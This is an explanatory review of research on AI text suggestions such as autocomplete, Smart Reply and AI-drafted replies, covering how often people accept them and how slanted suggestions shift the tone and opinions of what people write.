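# AI text suggestions: how often people accept them, and how they change what people say and think

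## What text suggestions are and how their influence is measured

A text suggestion is text that a system offers a writer, who can accept, edit or ignore it. Phone keyboards, email programs, word processors and chatbots offer suggestions. Researchers want to know how often people accept them with little or no checking, and whether slanted suggestions change the views people express and the views they hold afterwards.

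Suppose a woman is replying to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. She types "Social media has made it easier to" and pauses. The words "stay close to friends who live far away" appear in grey after her cursor. She presses the tab key to accept them, and her post now contains an argument in favour of social media. She may have been about to write that anyway, or she may have been about to write "spread lies". Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, built an editor much like this one. It requested a suggestion whenever the writer paused for 750 milliseconds, and each press of the tab key accepted one more word. They coined the term "latent persuasion" for the influence of a model that makes some opinions easier to write than others.

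### How a model continues a sentence

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a phrase, the software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole phrase is therefore a product. For three tokens:

P(w1, w2, w3 | text) = P(w1 | text) × P(w2 | text, w1) × P(w3 | text, w1, w2)

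The software also needs a rule for choosing what to suggest. It can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities or look for the most likely phrase, as *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) explains in its account of Google's one-tap email replies. Gmail's Smart Compose, which completes sentences as people type, looks for the most likely phrase. It extends several candidate phrases in parallel, keeps the most probable ones, and shows the best one only if its score passes a threshold (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Gmail Smart Compose*).

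The rule for choosing which phrase to show can amplify a model's slant. For example, after the words "On balance, social media is", a model might give "good" a probability of 60 percent and "bad" 40 percent. If the system picks at random according to those probabilities, about six in ten writers see "good". If it always shows the most likely phrase, every writer does.

### Where slant comes from

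A slanted assistant's suggestions favour one side of a question, by design or by accident. The slant can start with the training data. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and views that take up more of that text may become more probable in its output. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of three open model families and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the data correlated strongly with the positions the models took (r = 0.88).

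A correlation across three families can't show that the data caused the positions. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test in *State media control influences large language models* by giving Llama 2, an open model, extra training on news that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 examples, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to that government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction.

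After pre-training, developers train a model further on sample dialogues and on human preferences, to turn it into a usable assistant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after this stage by asking which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the seven were near neutral beforehand. Afterwards six of the seven had shifted in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country, most sharply Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. (Six out of seven is suggestive, but on a simple count it falls short of statistical significance.)

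Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in the later training, which seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that political positions are already present in most models before it. But Bladon and Bent measured attitudes to countries, while Ceron and colleagues measured attitudes to domestic policy. Bladon and Bent also concede that their multiple-choice test may miss leanings in models that have not yet had the later training. Both stages probably contribute, in proportions that vary by topic.

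An operator can also slant a finished model without further training, by adding an instruction that the user never sees. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reproduces the hidden prompt that turned GPT-4o, a general chat model, into an autocomplete tool. The prompt limits continuations to ten words, which must make sense at the cursor. It is neutral, but one added line could slant the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues placed an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society before the participant's text. When a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, the model tended to follow the participant, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's last sentence.

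Such instructions can override any lean the model already had. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work by Bućan and colleagues in which a persona written into the hidden prompt, rather than the choice of model, determined the answers to political questions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up South African racial politics. xAI said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, The Star reported in *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial...* (2025). The company then promised to publish Grok's hidden prompts (Kachwala, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, 2025).

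Finally, developers decide which of the model's outputs users see. Google's engineers restricted Smart Reply to a vetted set of responses, because the most likely reply to an email can be misspelt or rude. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) also describes a rule to ensure variety. If two of the three suggested replies are affirmative, the third must be negative, and vice versa. Without this rule, a person answering an invitation might see three ways to say yes. Chen and colleagues found that Smart Compose's model suggested "him" after a sentence about meeting an investor and "her" after one about a nurse, so they removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. These filters reduce slant, but a filter could just as easily add it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even an assistant with no political purpose has to present some framings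 and arguments rather than others.

### From one word to a whole passage

Forms of text suggestion differ in how much text they supply and in what happens if the writer does nothing. Autocorrect supplies the least, usually a single word, but it replaces what the writer typed automatically, and the change stands unless the writer undoes it. On iPhones it is on by default, and recent versions briefly underline the changed word, according to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone*. Next-word prediction shows likely words or phrases above the keyboard and inserts one only when the writer taps it.

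Short replies, such as those of Smart Reply, are complete messages that a person can choose with one tap. Inline suggestions, also called autocomplete, continue the writer's text at the cursor and range from the rest of a word to a sentence or two. The key that accepts them varies, and on Apple's devices it is the space bar, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off inline text predictions on your iPhone*. Since writers press the space bar after almost every word, some acceptances on those devices could be accidental.

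AI-assisted drafts supply the most text. A model writes a whole passage from a person's notes or text, and the person may then edit it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had models write some opinion paragraphs from only a person's rating of a political proposition on a scale from 0 to 100. A model given only a rating has to invent the reasons for the person's opinion, which leaves much more room for a slant than autocorrect does.

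### Accepting, reading, expressing and believing

Four facts about the woman with the half-finished sentence are easy to confuse: she accepted the suggested text, she read it, her post expresses a view, and she holds that view afterwards.

Acceptance is the easiest to observe because the key press is logged. Companies can therefore collect the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that people accept, more easily than any other figure. The rate doesn't distinguish between people who read the words before pressing the key, those who read them afterwards, and those who never read them, which researchers call unread acceptance. Jakesch and colleagues recorded every keystroke and how long people paused over suggestions, which helps a little, but a long pause is equally consistent with reading carefully and with ignoring the grey text while thinking about what to say next.

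A high acceptance rate does not demonstrate influence either. In one test of Smart Compose, Chen and colleagues checked how often a predicted phrase matched, word for word, what the email's writer had written next. Accepting a phrase that matches only saves typing.

The expressed view is the opinion that a reader or rater finds in the finished text. The writer's own careful reading can't replace measuring it, because a person can check a paragraph for mistakes, judge it fair, and miss that it sounds more certain than she is. Röttger and colleagues therefore separated the writer's approval of a text from other people's perception of it. Writers edited an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Other people then rated that paragraph and one the same writer had composed alone, without knowing which was which.

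Her attitude is the opinion she reports in a survey, apart from the text she wrote. She might have accepted the sentence because it was well put, or because she wanted to be finished, and still think social media does more harm than good. A writer who rejects every suggestion has still seen arguments for one side, and her opinion could move towards it without affecting her post. So whether a text is slanted is only weak evidence of whether its writer changed her mind.

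### The standard experiment

Researchers therefore measure expressed views and attitudes separately within the same experiment. Much of the later research is modelled on a study by Jakesch and colleagues. They recruited 1,506 American adults online and asked each to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 508 people an assistant that argued for social media, 491 an assistant that argued against it, and 507 no assistant. Everyone then answered a survey about social media. A separate group of 500 people labelled the sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one person labelled a sentence, their labels agreed 84 percent of the time.

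Random assignment lets researchers infer cause. If chance alone decides who gets which assistant, the groups should be alike on average in prior opinions, age, typing speed and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the assistant.

The people who wrote alone are the control group. Without them, a researcher couldn't separate the assistant's effect from the effect of spending several minutes writing about the subject. But the people with an assistant both saw slanted suggestions and had their writing interrupted, so comparing them with the control group mixes the two effects. Comparing the two slanted groups with each other removes the effects of interruption that they share. It also adds together the sizes of their shifts, which go in opposite directions, so it gives a bigger number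 than either comparison with the control group.

Asking for people's opinions before the task lets researchers track how each person's views change, but people may then stick to what they have just said. Jakesch and colleagues instead asked participants at the end what they had thought before they began. They admit that this is an imperfect proxy, since the assistant can also influence what participants remember.

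### How large is an effect?

Surveys use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference between groups into an effect size, d. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The control group averages 3.0, the group with a slanted assistant averages 3.2, and the standard deviation is 1.0. Then d = (3.2 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.2.

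By convention, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random person from the assisted group would score above a random person from the control group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. With a d of 0.5, it would be about 64 percent. The average doesn't show how many people shifted. An average shift of a fifth of a point could mean that everyone shifted by that much, or that one person in five shifted by a whole point and the rest didn't shift at all.

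Values of d can differ between studies even when answers move by the same amount. The same shift of 0.2 points gives a d of 0.4 if answers are spread only half as widely, so a topic on which people mostly agree can produce a larger d than a divisive one. Effects labelled "small" are also fairly typical in psychology. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* cites a review by Gandhi and colleagues in which the median published effect in the field was a correlation of 0.13 to 0.19, and perhaps no higher than 0.10 after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.10 is a d of about 0.2.

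### Answers that please the researcher

A participant might also report a changed opinion because she has guessed what the experiment is about and wants to help. Psychologists call this a demand effect. According to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, the idea comes from Martin Orne, who noticed how readily volunteers played the "good subject". The concern is greatest for the attitude survey, which asks about social media after participants have written about it. To guard against this, Jakesch and colleagues avoided putting the main question straight after the writing task and asked participants what they believed the study's purpose was.

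People who guess a study's purpose don't necessarily act on the guess, though. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested this by telling some of their 2,252 online participants what the researchers expected. In a game about sharing a dollar with a stranger, 57 percent of those told that the researchers expected generosity named it as the hypothesis, compared with 14 percent of those told nothing, but the two groups gave away nearly the same amount. Across all three experiments, the data typically ruled out demand effects of 0.20 standard deviations (d) or more.

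That is reassuring about medium-sized effects, but less so about an attitude shift of around 0.2, which is at the edge of what Woodley and colleagues could exclude. None of their tasks involved writing, either. Political topics may be harder still, because people who care about an issue may push against the hypothesis they think they have spotted, and the survey would then understate the assistant's influence. Woodley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which habitual players of violent video games played down their own aggression, believing that researchers wanted to link it to the games.

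## Email replies, phone keyboards and autocorrect: how often suggestions are accepted

The Smart Reply paper (2016) and the Smart Compose paper (2019), both by Google engineers, give the fullest accounts of how an email program picks its suggestions. Their models are far weaker than today's, but designers still have to decide which suggestions to show, in what order and how often. Those decisions partly determine how often people accept suggestions.

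### How Smart Reply chooses three replies

Kannan and colleagues built Smart Reply after finding that about a quarter of email replies contained 20 tokens or fewer. When a message arrives, a small neural network first estimates the probability that the recipient will answer it from a phone, using the words of the message and facts about the sender, such as whether the recipient has replied to that person before. If the probability is below a threshold, the recipient sees no suggestions, and only about 11 percent of messages met the threshold.

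For those messages, a larger network scores replies from the vetted list. The engineers compiled the list from the most common sentences in users' emails and grouped them by meaning ("thanks", "sorry", "cannot make it"), and human raters checked the groups. A reply's score is its probability given the incoming message, minus a penalty if the reply would suit almost any email. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the penalty pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten.

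The software then picked three replies, skipping any that meant the same as a better one. The model strongly favoured positive replies, perhaps because people tend to be less direct when they decline. The variety rule required a refusal, so the software searched again among negative replies only and put the best one in third place. The engineers wanted to give users "a real choice". When they turned off all the variety rules, clicks fell by about 7.5 percent.

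In 2016, people used Smart Reply for 10 percent of the replies they sent from phones in Inbox, Google's email app of the time. This is a share of replies sent, not of suggestions offered, so it isn't an acceptance rate. Dividing it by the 11 percent of messages that got suggestions doesn't give one either, because the 11 percent is a share of all incoming messages, including newsletters that nobody answers.

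### How Smart Compose decides when to interrupt

Smart Compose makes a fresh prediction at almost every keystroke, and Google required at least nine in ten predictions to arrive within 60 milliseconds. The model's input includes the subject line, the previous email and the date, so it can suggest "Happy new year" at the right time of year. To compare candidate phrases of different lengths, Chen and colleagues used a length-normalised score. In its usual form, for a phrase of n words, this is:

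score = (1/n) × log P(w1, …, wn | text)

Without the division by n, long phrases would nearly always score lower than short ones. Three words with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.73, and six such words have 0.53. After the division, both phrases score log 0.9, or about −0.105.

The engineers set the threshold for this score according to how often they wanted suggestions to appear, so the acceptance rate is partly a design choice. With a higher threshold, people would see fewer, safer suggestions. They would probably accept a larger share of them, but the system would supply less of their text. The length of suggestions also matters. In one tested model, one-word predictions matched what the writer had typed 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for five-word predictions.

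Chen and colleagues report that adapting suggestions to each user's past emails raised the click-through rate by about 6 percent in relative terms. They don't give an acceptance rate, so this could mean a rise from 10 percent to 10.6 or from 50 percent to 53. They also report that Smart Compose saved users over a billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users at the time, so the saving averaged roughly two-thirds of a character per user per week. Many of those users wrote in languages that Smart Compose didn't support, or hardly wrote at all, so those who used it must have saved far more.

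Jakesch and colleagues modelled their essay editor on Gmail's Smart Compose, but their editor kept extending each suggestion until it contained at least two sentences. Acceptance figures from Gmail therefore wouldn't apply to their experiment, even if Google published them.

### Why one person can have several acceptance figures

Suppose a manager writes 20 emails in a day, averaging 400 characters each. Her email program shows her 100 inline suggestions. She accepts 15, spread over 12 emails, and the accepted suggestions average 12 characters each.

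| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted (the acceptance rate) | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Emails containing accepted text | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Characters supplied by suggestions | 180 of 8,000 | about 2% |
| Users who accepted at least one suggestion | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All four figures are correct. A company can publish the last one to show that its product is popular, or the third to reassure people that they still write their own emails.

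Acceptance rates also depend on how many suggestions appear at once. Smart Reply shows three replies and the user can choose only one, so users can accept at most a third of the replies shown.

The share of characters that come from accepted suggestions is a poor guide to their influence. A one-tap "Yes" adds only three characters but may commit someone to a day of work. The share of messages containing accepted text is more useful, because it sets an upper limit on how many messages could have changed because someone accepted a suggestion.

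### Recent figures from email and office software

Google's newer tools supply much more text. Help Me Write drafts whole emails from a prompt. Suggested Replies, the successor to Smart Reply, drafts a response in the user's tone and style, which may make it harder to notice a phrase the user wouldn't have chosen. In January 2026, when Gmail had 3 billion users, Google announced in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* that both tools would be free to everyone, starting in the United States.

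The announcement contains no acceptance figures, but the company gave one to reporters. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reports that, in internal data, 70 percent of enterprise users who used Help Me Write in Gmail or Google Docs "took Gemini's suggestion". This is a share of users, like the last row of the table, so someone who asked for fifty drafts and kept one might count towards the 70 percent.

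Google has also said that its Gemini models provide over 2 billion "AI assists" a month in its office software, according to McKay's *Google's Latest Workspace Updates Push AI Deeper into Everyday Work*. We can't calculate an acceptance rate from this figure without knowing what counts as an assist and how many Google offered.

Hospitals have published better data, because their record systems log what staff do with each message. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who received AI-assisted draft replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. The study period covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff used 19.4 percent of the drafts, and use rose from 12 to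 20 percent after the hospital refined the prompts.

The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that never got a reply. The 19.4 percent probably refers only to answered messages, in which case staff used about 4 percent of all drafts (0.194 × 0.20).

A hospital study outside the English-speaking world found much higher use. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians chose to start from the draft in 58 percent of cases, but only 43 percent used more than a tenth of the text. Those who did kept about 86 percent of the draft. Low use seems more typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and concludes that adoption was low in real-world pilots and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

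I wouldn't expect ordinary email users to be as choosy as clinicians, who answer for the medical advice they send.

### What the logs leave out

These figures don't measure whether people read the text they accepted, but the Smart Reply logs offer some evidence. Of the suggestions that people used, 45 percent came from the first position, 35 percent from the second and 20 percent from the third. The third position usually held the reply that differed most from the others, often a refusal. People who tapped without reading would have sent many accidental refusals and presumably stopped using the feature, so most users probably did read these very short replies. The first position held the reply that the model scored highest, so people may have chosen it most often because it was the best or because it came first. Showing the three replies in random order would separate the two explanations.

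In the second hospital study, which involved longer text, clinicians who used the drafts spent less time writing but took longer between opening a message and acting on it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This would be expected if they were reading the drafts, but the result is an average, so it doesn't show how many clinicians sent a draft after a glance.

There is no good field estimate of how often people accept suggestions in email, phone keyboards or office software without reading them. To get one, researchers would need to track people's eyes as they work, or plant mistakes in suggestions and count how many remain in the text. An email company could hardly plant mistakes in the suggestions it shows its customers.

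### Reading suggestions on a phone takes time

People might skip reading suggestions because reading them can slow their typing. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, asked people to copy text on a mobile keyboard that showed suggestions all the time, never, or only when their probability passed a threshold. People pressed fewer keys when suggestions appeared more often, and they preferred having suggestions. But the suggestions slowed them down on average, because looking at a suggestion, judging it and selecting it took more time than pressing fewer keys saved.

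The experiment was probably small. A University of Cambridge article mentions a 2016 study of predictive text, apparently this one, with 17 participants who all used the same type of device.

Kannan and colleagues had judged in the same year that the effort of seeing an unused suggestion is "quite low". The two findings are compatible because Smart Reply's suggestions appear once, below an email that the person has just finished reading, whereas a phone keyboard changes its suggestions as the person types, dividing their attention between the suggestions and the keys.

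Longer suggestions may also be worth the time it takes to read them. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which people who received suggestions of whole emails edited rather than wrote, and finished sooner. People who received one sentence at a time felt more in control and wrote more original content.

*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), a far larger study, analysed typing by 37,370 volunteers who copied 15 English sentences on their own phones through a typing-test website. Only 13.9 percent used no typing aid. Among the rest, autocorrect changed 8 percent of words on average, and people picked 10 percent from the list of predictions.

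These percentages may be a little high. A website can't detect which button someone pressed on a phone keyboard, so the researchers inferred the use of typing aids from sudden changes in the text. In a check against screen recordings of 15 people, this method counted 102 selections from the prediction list when there were actually 87, and 43 autocorrections when there were 34.

Everyday use of predictions could be lower still. Palin and colleagues cite a field study by Buschek and colleagues in which 30 people used a special keyboard for three weeks. Word prediction was used by 27 of them, for an average of about 1.6 percent of their words. The keyboard was unfamiliar, which may have put them off. But they were writing their own messages, whereas someone copying a sentence already knows which word to look for in the list.

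Speed differed between the groups in Palin and colleagues' study:

| Typing aid | Average words per minute |
|---|---|
| Autocorrect only | 43.4 |
| None | 34.8 |
| Word prediction only | 32.8 |

These results don't show that autocorrect adds nine words a minute, because the volunteers chose their own settings. Fast typists may leave autocorrect on because they make slips at speed and don't want to stop, while slow typists have more to gain from predictions. In a smaller sample matched to the American population, neither autocorrect users nor prediction users differed significantly from people who used no aid. Still, the results fit Quinn and Zhai's explanation, because autocorrect is the only aid that doesn't require the typist to look at anything.

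Researchers still poorly understand the psychology of how typists fit word suggestions into their typing. This is partly why Li and Feit (2026) built a computer model of the process in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*.

### Autocorrect treats silence as consent

Autocorrect saves that time by changing words automatically, so the writer has to notice a change and undo it to get her own word back. Changes are easy to miss on a phone because many people watch the keys as they type and have to look up to see their text.

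A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let n be the probability that a writer notices a proposed change, and a the probability that she approves of it once she has noticed. Assume that she acts on her opinion every time. Then:

- if she has to accept the change, it goes through with probability n × a
- if she has to undo it, it stands with probability 1 − n × (1 − a)

Suppose a writer notices 30 percent of changes and approves of half of those. If changes take effect only when she accepts them, 15 percent go through, but if they take effect automatically and she has to undo the ones she doesn't want, 85 percent stand. Her opinions and attentiveness are the same in both cases. The difference between the two rates always equals the share of changes she doesn't notice, which here is 70 percent.

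Autocorrect changes words automatically, which usually works well for spelling because most corrections are right. Palin and colleagues found that people who used only autocorrect typed faster than people who used no aid, and left errors in about the same share of their text (2.4 percent, compared with 2.3 percent). But because the changes are automatic, a correction that stays in the text is very weak evidence that the writer wanted it.

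### Gene names that turned into dates

Scientific papers are one of the few places where researchers can count automatic changes that nobody undid. Geneticists often publish Excel spreadsheets of genes with their papers, and some genes have names that look like dates. When a researcher types or pastes in SEPT2, short for Septin 2, Excel converts it to "2-Sep" without warning. Likewise, MARCH1 becomes "1-Mar". Excel uses a fixed rule rather than a language model, but as with autocorrect, the user has to notice the change and undo it.

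Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, wrote software to find gene names that Excel had converted. They searched the files attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015, then opened the suspect files to confirm the errors. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6 percent) contained converted names, with an average of about 34 each. Some errors were in the first few lines of a file, which suggested to Ziemann and colleagues that nobody had reviewed those files properly. In 166 files, nothing else identified the gene, so a reader couldn't work out the original name.

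The finding attracted a lot of attention, but the error rate did not fall between 2014 and 2020. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists from those years, or 30.9 percent. The share was 30.1 percent in 2014 and 31.4 percent in 2020. The overall figure is higher than in the first study because Abeysooriya and colleagues searched a wider range of journals and also looked for five-digit numbers, which appear when someone reformats a converted date.

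The researchers who wrote these papers had every reason to get their data right, and their co-authors, reviewers and editors could have caught the errors. *Cell* and *Nature*, two of the most prestigious journals in biology, had higher error rates than most, at 53 and 44 percent. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspect this is because papers in those journals include more and longer gene lists, though they didn't test it.

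These studies measure the share of papers with errors, which can't show how often people miss an automatic change. A paper counts as affected if it contains a single converted name among thousands, which makes people look more careless than they were. But many gene lists contain no name that Excel would convert, so the error rate among papers that were at risk must be higher than 30.9 percent. No one knows how many conversions authors caught and fixed before publication.

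It's also unclear how far the result applies to emails and essays. People rarely read a spreadsheet line by line, as they might read a short email, so they may miss more errors in it. But a date in a column of gene names is easier to notice than a fluent phrase that changes the meaning of a sentence.

The errors persisted after the second study. *Gene Updater*, which presents a tool for repairing them, found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names that a group of journals published in June 2022. Spreadsheet makers have had more success than appeals to authors. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, it didn't change gene names. The committee that approves human gene names renamed the genes instead. SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 is now MARCHF1, names that Excel doesn't convert to dates.

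## Reviews, captions and cultural essays: how ordinary suggestions change tone and content

A restaurant review has no correct version, so researchers can't measure the effect of suggestions by counting errors, as they can with gene names that have turned into dates. Instead, they have to compare reviews that people wrote with different suggestions, or with none. They have run such experiments on reviews, picture captions, chats, short essays and work emails, and nearly all measured the text rather than the writer's attitude.

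### Why a review keyboard leans towards praise

People post more good reviews than bad ones, so a keyboard trained on reviews will tend to suggest praise, even if nobody intends it to. The average restaurant review in the Yelp data that Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) used for *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* gave 3.6 stars out of 5. To correct for this bias, they trained their keyboard on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating.

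The keyboard's suggested phrases still leaned positive. Researchers stopped partway through existing reviews and asked crowd workers which was more positive, the phrase the keyboard suggested or the words the reviewer had written next. At the start of a sentence, the workers picked the suggested phrase in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions had no clear lean.

It isn't clear why balancing the ratings didn't balance the suggestions. Arnold and colleagues point out that even one-star reviews contain friendly phrases, and that some praise the restaurant before complaining.

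### Slanted suggestions, slanted tone

They then tested whether the slant in the suggestions affected the finished reviews. Thirty-eight people each named four restaurants they knew, two better than average and two worse, and gave each a star rating. They reviewed all four on their own phones. The keyboard's suggestions favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two, so the researchers could compare reviews by the same person under both conditions.

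To make suggestions more positive, the software generated 400 candidate phrases and estimated how likely each was to come from a five-star review. It then replaced the most probable phrases with more positive ones, if the replacement was at least 36 percent as probable as the original. The negative version used one-star reviews instead. Without the 36 percent limit, the most extreme phrases were often ungrammatical or irrelevant, and people in early trials ignored suggestions that seemed irrelevant.

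Raters scored each sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content and, separately, for negative content. Positive content averaged 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones (d ≈ 0.37). That difference was 77 percent as large as the effect of giving the restaurant one more star. Negative content didn't differ significantly between the two.

The "negative" suggestions were a weak test because they were still slightly positive on average. The positive suggestions did not differ significantly in tone from those of the unmodified keyboard, so an ordinary keyboard trained on reviews may encourage praise about as much as one built to favour it. Everyone in this experiment wrote with suggestions, so it can't show how much either version changed what people would have written alone.

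In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 291 pairs of crowd workers discuss a policy question by text chat. Some pairs saw suggested replies from Google's software, some saw only positive suggestions ("I like it"), some saw only negative ones ("I don't get it"), and some saw none. Software scored the emotional tone of the messages. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions (d = 0.35) or Google's suggestions (d = 0.32).

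Google's suggested replies did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who had Google's suggestions available sent slightly more positive messages, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.04). So there is good evidence that strongly slanted suggestions change the tone of a conversation, but much weaker evidence that Google's own suggestions did.

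### Suspecting a partner of using suggested replies

That earlier experiment also looked at how people judge each other. Researchers randomly decided, separately for each person in 219 pairs, whether to show Google's suggested replies. Neither person knew what the other could see. Suggested replies made up 14.3 percent of messages, and people who had them sent about 10 percent more messages per minute. Afterwards, everyone rated their partner and guessed how often the partner had used suggested replies.

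The more people suspected their partner of using ready-made replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they judged the partner to be, and the less close they felt. This is only a correlation. The bad impression may have come first, since a partner's curtness may itself lead someone to suspect ready-made replies.

Actual use had the opposite effect. When partners used more suggested replies, people rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. This is better evidence of cause, because the experiment randomly assigned whose partners had access to the replies. The two findings are compatible because people were poor at guessing how much their partners used the replies. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in people's guesses.

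### Captions lose their unusual words

Suggestions can also change what people mention. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) reports a study in which 109 people each captioned 12 pictures on a phone, with a bonus promised for the most specific and accurate captions. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the pictures and none for another four. For the other four, it showed suggestions only when its confidence in them was high, which was meant to be about half the time.

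The researchers counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They tested every caption this way, including those written without suggestions, so the measure describes the text and not how someone entered it.

| Suggestions shown | Words per caption | Unpredictable words |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Always | 13.9 | 5.6 |
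| Only when confident | 13.4 | 5.8 |

People used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption when they had suggestions. One relatively unpredictable caption in the data described "an old brown train" leaving a small station beside "a baby blue building". A more predictable caption for the same picture mentioned only a train and "a quaint train station".

Arnold and colleagues propose two ways this could happen. In substitution, a writer who was going to type "hitter" sees "man" and takes it instead. In skipping, a writer about to type "green" in "a green tennis court" sees the suggestion "tennis" and taps it, leaving out "green". Of the captions people wrote without suggestions, 69 percent contained at least one word that the keyboard could have led them to skip. The most common unpredictable words were "red" and "white". People used slightly fewer colour words when suggestions were always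 on, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested again on new data.

Showing suggestions less often, by hiding those that scored below a threshold, didn't bring the lost words back. This matters for products such as Smart Compose, which do the same. The one clear benefit of suggestions was fewer typing errors. Of the 124 captions with such errors, 73 came from the third of captions that people wrote without suggestions.

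### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether suggestions make writing less culturally distinctive. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short texts in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants received inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

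The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, though the researchers hadn't told it to favour American topics.

Participants accepted 12.3 percent of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, but accepted text made up 53 percent of the average Indian essay and 42 percent of the average American one. A text can be half machine-written despite a low acceptance rate because each accepted suggestion adds several words. People dismissed more than two-thirds of the rejected suggestions within half a second by continuing to type, so they may hardly have read them.

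Indians finished 35 percent faster with suggestions and Americans 30 percent faster, and the time saved did not differ significantly. The paper's summary states that Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions, but this is true only when efficiency is measured as writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions, which lowers their score on that measure even if they save just as much time.

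To measure style, the researchers used software that turns each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that essays with similar content and wording get similar lists. They compared two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing had shifted, the researchers compared each country's assisted essays with the other country's unassisted ones. Suggestions moved Indian essays towards American ones (d = 0.22) more than they moved American essays towards Indian ones (d = 0.12).

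These comparisons look more precise than they are. The 0.48 is an average over 2,784 pairs of essays, but only 53 people wrote the essays, and each essay appears in many pairs. The significance tests treat the pairs as independent, so they understate how easily chance could produce these differences.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers trained a simple program to tell whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for unassisted essays and 83.5 percent for assisted ones. For the leave emails, which have no festivals or foods to reveal the writer's nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9 percent without assistance to 60 percent with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

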